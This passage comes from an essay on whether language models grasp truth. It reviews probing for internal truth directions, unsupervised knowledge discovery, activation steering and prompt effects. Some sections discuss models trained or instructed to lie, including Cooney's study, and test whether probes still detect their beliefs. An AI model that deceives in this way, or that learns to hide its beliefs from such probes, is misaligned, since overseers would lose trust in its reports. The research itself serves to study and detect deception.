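In the same study, Mancoridis and Hitzig found something like model B when they gave the models medical cases on which doctors had confirmed that earlier AI answers were wrong. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes. The study tested concepts such as heart attack and drug interaction, not truth, so the result isn't evidence about the schema. It does show that real models can agree with themselves more often without being more accurate.

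A model that judges its answer when told to may only be following the instruction, so Yang and Jia looked for unprompted retractions. In their example, a model is asked to name a politician born in New York City and answers Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that the model had the information to reject that answer. Then they let the model continue writing after the answer and counted how often it took the answer back.

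The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 per cent of them on one set of questions and 15 per cent on another, and two other models of similar size retracted between 1.5 and 13 per cent. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong between 77 and 99 per cent of the time. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working and often include remarks like "Wait, no, that's not right", so these low rates don't describe the most capable current systems.

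In this design, no user objects to the answer, so a retraction can't be an attempt to please someone. But the difficulty that came up with infants and coding agents remains, because a model that writes "that's not right" may only be following the usual pattern of text that contains corrections.

### Could the models be reciting?

The main objection to all these tests is that a model might give the right answers by repeating what philosophers have written about truth, without having the concept itself. Models' training text contains the equivalence schema, the liar paradox and many explanations of both.

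An experiment on a related puzzle gives the objection some support. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on such sentences. They made 200 of them, along with a sensible version and a self-contradictory version of each, attributed them to a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense.

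Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not help the models. Zheng and colleagues then changed the story so that Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment. She was no longer asserting the first half, so the absurdity should disappear. Acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. It rose much less for the control sentences, which shows that the models were doing more than remembering a particular string of words.

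The models did worse on the next test. Zheng and colleagues described various combinations of evidence and belief, and asked the models what they could say in each. Where the evidence showed that *p* but the speaker believed the opposite, the models would assert only not-*p*. But when asked separately what situation a speaker might be in if she said "*p*, but I don't believe it", the models chose that same situation. So they expected a speaker to say something they would never have said in her place. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned "Moore" in their written reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a rule about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

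Naming Moore does not by itself suggest that a model fails to understand assertion, since a philosophy lecturer who understands it well would name him too. The mismatch is more serious, because someone who understood the rule as a rule about asserting would apply it in the same way to her own assertions and to other people's.

Several test designs make recitation less likely. One replaces "true" with a new word. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how the linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld did something similar for "know", using the invented verb "knopinion", which means *know* in "she knopinions whether it rained" and *have an opinion* in "she knopinions that it rained". He was studying how easily simple networks learn such verbs. With language models, we could introduce "blick" through examples in which Ben calls a lucky guess blick and refuses to call a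 well-supported mistake blick. We could then test whether the model uses "blick" correctly with negations and with claims it hasn't been told. A second invented word, applied to claims the evidence supports whether or not they are true, would make a good control.

The new word stops a model from reusing memorised sentences about "true", but the model may work out that "blick" means *true* and then use what it has read about truth. Keeping the definition out of the prompt makes this harder, though a capable model can probably still do it.

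Invented facts rule out a different kind of memorization. If a story is about a coin that Ana has just dropped down a drain, the model can't have read the answer elsewhere and has to use what the story says. Such stories would be a good way to test Contrast and Opacity, which seem not to have been tested directly with the word "true". The model could still follow a familiar pattern, because many stories involve lucky guesses and lost coins.

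Researchers can avoid prompting a model to recite by watching what it does when nobody has mentioned truth, as Yang and Jia did. A stronger test would give a model a long task in which one of its early claims turns out to be false, and check whether it also withdraws the conclusions it drew from that claim. Reciting the Norm of Belief wouldn't help, because the model would have to notice which conclusions depended on the mistake. Such behaviour is harder to score, though, and training may have taught it as a separate habit of careful work.

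People also learn "true" from what others say, so learning it from text is not in itself a reason to deny that a model has the concept. A model that explained the rules for "true" correctly but didn't follow them in its own claims would support the objection. Zheng and colleagues found such a gap for belief and assertion, but nobody seems to have looked for one with truth.

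## Searching a model's internal states for truth

A model's answers to questions about truth may only repeat text from its training, so researchers can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give practical reasons for looking for beliefs in a model's internal states. We can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. But we can read and alter every internal state of a model, which nobody can do with a person. They also thought that models did too little for us to infer beliefs from their behaviour. Coding agents have since weakened this last reason, but the others still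 hold.

### Training a probe

Like the probes for Othello-GPT's board, a truth probe works only from a model's activations and never from the text itself. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They write statements on one topic, such as which countries various cities are in, and label each one true or false.
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.
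3. They look for a direction in the space of activations along which the true statements separate from the false ones.
4. They test the direction on new statements, first on the same topic and then on others.

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each statement, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, −1). To score a statement, we multiply its first number by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0, so we can set the boundary halfway, at 2.5. A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true.

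The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores the false statement higher gives 0.

Some probes are flexible enough to find patterns almost anywhere, so a good score may reflect the probe rather than the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, whereas all four scored 1.0 on the real model. The difference the probes found between true and false statements must therefore come from the model's training.

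The probe may still have found a difference other than truth. If the true statements in step 1 happened to be shorter, a probe could succeed by detecting length. Testing on new topics rules out such a difference only if it doesn't recur in those topics.

### Probabilities that add up to one

Labelled probes can only learn from statements that people can label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels and was designed to work even where people don't know the answers. It takes yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activations for each "Yes" copy, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just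 detect which word came last.

The probe turns each copy's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the answer is correct. Call these numbers *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No". The method searches for the probe with the smallest average penalty, where the penalty for each question is

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first part penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence, since one of the two should be close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The 0.3 for "No" implies 0.7 for "Yes", so the consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04. The confidence penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.13. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8.

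| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the method needs both penalties. A probe could output 0.5 for everything if there were no confidence penalty, or 0 for everything if there were no consistency penalty.

The consistency penalty is a numerical version of the negation platitude, that it is not true that *p* exactly when it is true that not-*p*. In principle, it also penalises a probe that tracks warrant instead of truth. Before anyone looks at Wright's coin, neither "heads" nor "not heads" is warranted, so a probe that outputs 1 for "warranted" and 0 for "not warranted" would give both statements 0. This is the last row of the table, which has the highest penalty. But the penalty only separates truth from warrant when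 the evidence is neutral, and Burns and colleagues used questions with clear answers.

The method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests that the activations can carry the right answer even when the output is wrong. Putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was imitating falsehoods.

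The method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues suggest using "and" to identify it. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains this combined statement is the false one. In their main experiments, they took a shortcut and chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

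### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question with an odd number of letters, and do the reverse for every other question. Its two numbers always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero even though its answers don't depend on truth.

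The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the search on film reviews, which the probes had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, some of them perfectly.

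Nobody would add these words in practice, but real text is full of people's opinions. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion of each one, which was positive or negative at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion, not whether the review itself was positive. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

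A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. In this one, Alice identified the topic of a text, and the examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final question. Even so, nearly half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in the random numbers the search started from.

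The deeper problem is that a model needs to track what many different people believe in order to predict what they write. Any consistent person's opinions satisfy the negation platitude. Adding more logical conditions, such as one for "and", would not help much, because a consistent astrologer's opinions would satisfy those too. The truth differs from the astrologer's opinions because it depends on how things are, as the Correspondence platitude requires, and it is hard to see how to express that as a formula about activations.

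### Statements containing "not"

Probes trained on labelled statements have a similar weakness. A probe can classify its training statements correctly by using a feature that correlates with truth in them, but it will then fail on statements where that correlation doesn't hold. In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a probe developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell failed on statements containing "not". They also found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

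In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark responded by testing Meta's LLaMA-2 models on much simpler statements and their negations. True and false statements separated clearly along straight lines, even without instructions to judge them. But the direction of separation sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated in opposite directions. One explanation is that the model represented whether *x* was larger than *y*, which correlates with truth in the first kind of statement and with falsehood in the second. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

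Negations also helped Marks and Tegmark rule out the possibility that the direction tracked how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about where cities are, but −0.63 for the negated versions. A probe that worked for both could not be relying on probability alone.

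Marks and Tegmark also looked for activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They gave the model a few statements, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced some of its activations with those from a second run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far this moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing activations over the city's name had a large effect, which is unsurprising, since this changes which city the statement is about. Replacing them over the end of the statement also had a large effect, and they suggest that the model stores information there about whether the whole statement is true. They also changed activations along their truth direction, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

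Like the changes to Othello-GPT's board, these interventions show that the model uses the information, but not what the information is. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. An obvious alternative is that it has found whether a statement is commonly believed. Nearly everyone who has heard of Paris believes that it is in France and rejects the claim that it isn't, so adding "not" reverses this feature just as it reverses truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, which makes it hard to distinguish common belief from truth. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably detect an overlap between what people widely accept and what is true.

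Popular myths can help distinguish a representation of truth from one of popular belief. If a direction learned from plain facts marked "People use only 10 per cent of their brains" as false, it would not simply be tracking popular belief. Farquhar and colleagues tested their label-free probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from such misconceptions. Accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt and improved when the prompt included an instruction to give literal answers about the real world. This is a reason to doubt that the method found a fixed representation of truth, because the instruction doesn't change which answers are true. Even a direction that classified myths correctly might be tracking what reference works say.

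### Larger models and later layers

Bao and colleagues disagreed with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes failed on statements with "not". They thought a simple probe can find a truth direction if the model has one, but weaker models may not have one. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations.

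| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a topic could pass with a probe only slightly better than guessing. Passing on six out of six topics therefore doesn't mean the probes were reliable on every topic. The kind of probe made little difference for the more capable models, which supports Bao and colleagues' claim that the models caused the earlier failures.

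A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, focusing on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

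A signal for "these two names belong together" would explain this pattern. It would be equally strong for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that relied on it would label both true. Later layers seem to account for the "not". A researcher who looked at only one layer of this model could therefore conclude that it has no truth direction or an excellent one, depending on the layer.

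Poulis and colleagues also found that instructions change the direction. They compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two versions gave directions nearly at right angles, so knowing one would reveal almost nothing about the other. Directions for differently worded instructions were much more alike. Burns and colleagues had warned that their method would work only if a model actively evaluates what it reads. A model may evaluate a statement differently when asked whether it is correct.

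The hardest tests involved several steps. One probe did well at judging whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France, which it could do by checking each city, without counting. On lists of five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about which of those statements were true, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

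Probes sometimes transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained only on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on simple facts about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Sums and cities have little in common, so the probe must have found something fairly general, though only for statements that the model can judge in one or two steps. Poulis and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no models above 9 billion parameters, so larger systems may do better on long lists and sums.

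### A third signal

All these probes classify statements as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a model may have no information about whether a statement is true. The statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that has never come across Bissau can hardly represent it as false. A probe trained to classify it as false is learning from the researchers' knowledge rather than the model's.

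They therefore wrote statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and trained separate probes to detect statements that are true, false or neither. The probes also used informative words from anywhere in the statement, instead of only the end. They tested this method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. It transferred to new topics better than the other methods. Ordinary probes, which can only choose between true and false, often classified the invented statements as one or the other with high confidence.

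Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for true and false did not point in exactly opposite ways, as they would if true and false were opposite ends of a single scale. They measured how many separate directions the two amounted to and got 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two independent directions. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related features, not as simple opposites.

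The third signal may be less interesting than it looks, because a probe for "neither" could work by detecting unfamiliar names such as "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to stand in for what a model doesn't know needs further checking. Real but obscure towns would be a better test.

Their definitions also make "true" close to "warranted". Under them, a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither otherwise. By this standard, "heads" and "not heads" are both "neither" for Wright's unseen coin. A model can lack support for a claim without having support for its negation, so if the probes detect support, we would expect the signals for true and false not to be opposites. In ordinary cases like the coin's, however, either the claim or its negation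 is true, even when the model has too little support for both.

Another of Bao and colleagues' results fits this reading. Their probes, trained on general facts, did better than chance at telling accurate summaries of news articles from inaccurate ones. A summary counted as accurate if the article supported it, whether or not the article was true. The same probes therefore responded both to what a model had learned in training and to what a given passage supported. This makes the signal look more like a record of the model's judgments than a representation of truth as something distinct from them. It doesn't show that models lack the concept of truth, since people who have the concept also accept some claims, reject others and suspend judgment on the rest.

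Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then tested whether the directions affect what models produce. They cut off a statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations along the direction for "true", forwards and then backwards. Each time they measured the change in the probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The random ending is a control, because a large enough shift will disturb a model's predictions in general. Their measure is the extra effect on the correct ending, divided by the unexplained variation in the results.

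Their own direction had an effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference-of-averages direction that Marks and Tegmark had favoured. Another direction, from a 2024 method that treats positive and negative statements separately, reached 0.411 but did worse at classifying statements. So a direction can influence a model's output even if it doesn't reliably identify which statements are true. The low score for the difference of averages doesn't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark's result, because they changed how older models treated finished statements, while the "Riga" test measures how models complete an unfinished one.

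### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief. *Accuracy* means it generally matches the facts, at least on subjects the model has learned about. *Coherence* means it classifies related claims consistently. *Uniformity* means it works the same way across subjects and kinds of statement. *Use* means the model relies on it to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

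Probes classify simple facts very accurately but are less accurate on a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each and kept only the answers that a probe classified as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 per cent. The probe kept 80 per cent of the answers, so it must have rejected only about a third of the wrong ones, though it also rejected very few right ones.

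A probe should also track what a model believes when the model says something else. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested this on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, using their written reasoning to establish their beliefs. Two probes and a method based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. Lying models are a demanding test, but they are the kind of case where it matters most whether a probe detects beliefs or something that usually accompanies them.

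The evidence on coherence covers "and" and "or" as well as "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, and the probes transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on several topics they did better with "and". This is stronger evidence than transfer to new facts, because the model has to combine the truth values of the two parts. Knowing only which names belong together would not be enough to do that reliably.

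| Standard | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Near-perfect classification of simple facts | Weak on sums with several steps; poor on models trained to lie | Good for simple facts, poor for harder cases |
| **Coherence** | Transfer to "not" on all six topics in the most capable model that Bao and colleagues tested, and to "and" and "or" in a smaller one | Early layers get negations backwards; weaker models fail | Fair, and better in more capable models |
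| **Uniformity** | Transfer from one-step sums to facts about cities | The direction changes with the layer, the instructions and the number of steps | Weak |
| **Use** | Changing activations changes verdicts and completions | Effects vary greatly between directions; Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues did not test use | Fair, from few studies |

Lack of uniformity is the most serious weakness in the evidence for a concept of truth. The word "true" applies in the same sense to a claim about Paris, a sum and a count of cities. If a model has one internal signal for city facts and another for counting, it may have separate habits of checking rather than a single concept of truth. But people also check sums and geography in different ways and still reach the same kind of verdict. A model might do the same, and probes at one layer could detect the checking but miss the verdict. Poulis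 and colleagues looked at every layer, which makes this less likely for the models they studied, but they probed only the final token and looked only for linear separation.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, use is the closest to the true-or-false tag that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that no current model may meet their standards, and say that describing models as having beliefs would then probably not be very useful.

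### Truth directions and the concept

A direction that fully met all four standards would show that the model sorts statements by whether they are true, or at least by whether it takes them to be true. Nora sorted her cards in the same way, except that the model's sorting is internal. We already know that such sorting doesn't require the concept of truth.

Suppose the talking clock that checks a radio signal has a wire in its checking circuit that carries a current only when the clock's time is right. A probe attached to the wire would score an AUROC of 1, and the clock does use the wire, since it stays silent when there is no current. The wire fails on uniformity because it covers only the time of day. But adding a million more wires, for subjects such as the weather, the tides and capital cities, would not make the clock think of a claim as true.

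Having the concept of truth doesn't require excellent accuracy. A medieval astronomer could have the concept and still believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. If we could read his brain, we should look for a state that is active when he considers that statement. A probe that marked the statement as false would be tracking the astronomical facts rather than his beliefs. When a model is mistaken about some statements, researchers who train probes on correct labels therefore risk selecting against the state they are looking for.

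What else a model would need to have the concept of truth depends on which account of the concept is right. On Asay's account, it would be enough if the signal belonged to propositional thoughts. A signal that tracks how "not", "and" and "or" affect a statement's truth is some evidence of such thoughts. On Horwich's account, the signal would have to be connected to the word "true". The experiment with Chicago and Toronto provides some evidence of this connection, because the activations at the end of the statement affected whether the model output "TRUE". The evidence would be stronger if the same activations also supported inferences from "Everything Ana said is true" to particular things that Ana said.

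Davidson's condition requires a model to represent somebody's belief as false. Farquhar and colleagues designed the experiments with Alice for another purpose, but the results are relevant here. The activations separated the reviews by Alice's opinion and, less prominently, by whether the review was actually positive, so the model had both pieces of information it would need to recognise her mistakes. Nobody looked for a further signal that combined them, active when Alice was wrong and inactive when she was right, whether the review was positive or negative. If such a signal also appeared when the model found a mistake in its own earlier answer, it would be a good candidate for a representation of error.

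Dummett and Price would also ask whether the signal affects how the model treats assertions. A signal for "false" might lead the model to withdraw a claim or correct a user, or it might only make one country's name less likely than another's. Steering the model along the direction and watching for such changes, as the next section describes, tests this better than training another probe.

Probes could still help separate truth from warrant. Researchers could train a probe on plain facts, then test it on invented stories in which Ben makes a lucky guess or a well-supported mistake about how a coin landed. They would apply the probe to the model's activations after the statement "Ben's claim was true" or "The coin landed heads". None of the three probe studies from 2025 and 2026 includes such stories. But by the end of each story, the reader has good evidence of how the coin landed, so a signal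 for what is now well supported would still match the truth. The researchers would therefore also need stories in which nobody ever finds the coin. In these stories, a signal for truth should mark "It landed heads or it landed tails" as true but leave both halves undecided, and a separate signal should indicate that Ben's guess may be right even though nobody will ever have a reason to think so.

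## Experiments that change a model's context, internal states or training

If the wire in the radio-checked clock led nowhere, a probe on it would still score perfectly, but cutting it would not affect the announcements. A language model's activations may also contain signals that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change something, such as the activations, the text before a question or the model's training, and see what else changes.

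Even if a model uses a signal, we may not know what the signal tracks. The model may have learned something about truth, or only which kind of speaker is talking and what that speaker would say next. In the second case, it would be like an actor imitating a careful doctor, who says many true things about medicine but is wrong wherever the doctor would be.

### Shifting activations as a model writes

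Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed an early method for making a model's answers more truthful without retraining it. They noticed that a probe classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false about 40 percentage points more accurately than LLaMA-7B answered the questions. The probe had the easier task, because it only had to judge answers and could get half of them right by guessing. Still, the gap suggested that the model had information it wasn't using in its answers.

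The method works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head. Many did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83 per cent of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and found a direction for each with the difference-of-averages method. Then, for every token the model wrote, they changed each chosen head's output as follows:

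new output = old output + *α* × *σ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and *α* is the strength of the shift. With *α* = 15 and *σ* = 0.2, the head's activations move 3 units along the direction.

The table gives the results for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The combined score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. The last column is the average prediction penalty, −ln *p*, on ordinary web text.

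| Model | Truthful (%) | Combined score (%) | Penalty on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 2.56 |
| Alpaca, shifted | 66.6 | 65.1 | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 2.63 |
| Vicuna, shifted | 88.6 | 74.0 | 3.36 |

Alpaca's truthfulness doubled, but both Alpaca and Vicuna became worse at predicting text. The rise in Alpaca's penalty was equivalent to the typical probability of the correct next token falling from about 8 to 5 per cent. The informative share of Vicuna's answers, calculated by dividing its combined score by its truthfulness, fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. As the shifts grew stronger, LLaMA-7B's combined score rose and then fell, because it replied "I have no comment" more often.

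The effect depended on the direction of the shift. Shifting LLaMA-7B along the difference of averages raised its combined score from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. The directions that the probes had learned for classifying answers raised it only to 34.8, and random directions only to 31.2. In a separate comparison using 5 per cent of the questions, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5 per cent, against 43.5 for the shift.

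Li and colleagues then used the same directions on three other tests, without adjusting anything. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on questions people typed into Google, from 89.6 to 91.1 on trivia, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On each test, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The gains are modest, but they make it unlikely that the directions captured only a quirk of TruthfulQA.

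They could still have captured a kind of speaker rather than truth. Doubting popular myths raises a model's score on TruthfulQA, so the shift may have made the model write like a careful sceptic, who would usually be right about myths and probably do well at trivia too. Testing the model on surprising truths would help to separate the two explanations. For example, wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, although this sounds like a myth. The model should become more likely to accept claims like this if the shift is towards truth, and less likely if it is towards scepticism.

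### What the prompt asserts

Researchers can also change the text that comes before a claim instead of changing the activations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of premises and conclusions to do this. One prompt describes a picture of four children playing in water and then says the children are wet. Other prompts contain a school science question, relevant facts and a proposed answer.

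On the science questions, one probe for Llama-2-7B gave the proposed answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78, even though the probe had learned its direction from examples without premises. When the prompt called the same premises *incorrect*, the average was 0.59.

That last figure suggests that the model partly accepted what the prompt asserted and partly relied on what it already knew. If it had only accepted the prompt's assertions, calling a supporting premise incorrect should have left the probability at 0.50 or lowered it. If it had relied only on what it already knew, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, the probability should have stayed near 0.78. Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B, and found that the one trained to follow instructions relied more on what the prompt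 asserted, at least in its later layers.

The probes' output also changed with premises that should have made no difference. For probes trained on examples without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters changed the output about as much, on average, as a relevant premise did. Training on examples with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it, so the output doesn't depend only on truth.

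When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for a premise away from "true", the conclusions it supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and the conclusions it contradicted became more probable. This is more relevant to the concept of truth than a change in the model's next word, because changing how the model represented one claim affected how it represented others in the way that logic requires. But a consistent speaker's beliefs affect one another in the same way, so the model may only be representing what a speaker believes.

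### Told to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False", sometimes after telling them to be honest and sometimes to be deceptive. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97 per cent of simple statements correctly when told to be honest and 10 per cent when told to be deceptive. Mistral-7B hardly followed the deceptive instruction and was still right 92 per cent of the time.

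In Llama and Google's Gemma-2-9B, probes could predict the answer that each instruction called for. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its information about the facts and swaps the answer in later layers, though they say the probes can't prove this. The probe results don't even favour this explanation, because the instructed lie is always the opposite of the truth. A probe can therefore predict the lie either by detecting the planned answer or by detecting the truth and reversing it. A more informative test would be to train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it, unchanged, under the deceptive one. If the probe still marked "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true while the model was about to answer "False", it would not be tracking the model's planned answer.

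Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations in terms of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the features under the deceptive and honest instructions differed most around layers 10 to 16. The honest instruction made little difference compared with no instruction about honesty. A few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. These might be related to lying, or they might only indicate that the prompt has described the assistant as dishonest, which is information about the speaker. Long and colleagues did not test the effect of altering the features.

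### The world, the role or the next answer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these possibilities in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and supplied each possible answer in turn. In the model's internal representations, they found a direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. On new science questions, wrong answers now scored higher than right ones along that direction, so it had probably been tracking which answer was appropriate to give.

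They therefore looked for a better direction by including opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data. This second direction gave correct answers higher scores with or without those prompts, but it reversed in longer role-plays. In one of these, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the direction ranked false answers to questions about the conversation's subject above true ones, while its ranking of answers to basic science questions hardly changed. This happened even though Gemma was only processing a script, not writing its side of the conversation.

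| Situation | If the signal follows the actual world | If it follows what the speaker believes | If it follows the next answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day, questions about science | Stays the same | Stays the same | Reverses | First direction reversed; second trained to stay the same |
| Chakra role-play, questions about its subject | Stays the same | Reverses | Reverses | Reversed |
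| Chakra role-play, questions about science | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Roughly the same |

The second direction best fits the column for the speaker's beliefs, and two further results support this. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the signal swung between the two sides. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect than a role-play, so it seems to matter that the model is producing the speaker's words and not just reading about a speaker.

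These reversals are also a problem for steering. Lampinen and colleagues report that shifting activations along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A shift that makes a model more accurate at the start might make it less accurate once it has taken on a role, so accuracy gains measured on separate questions, like those of Li and colleagues, may not hold in long conversations.

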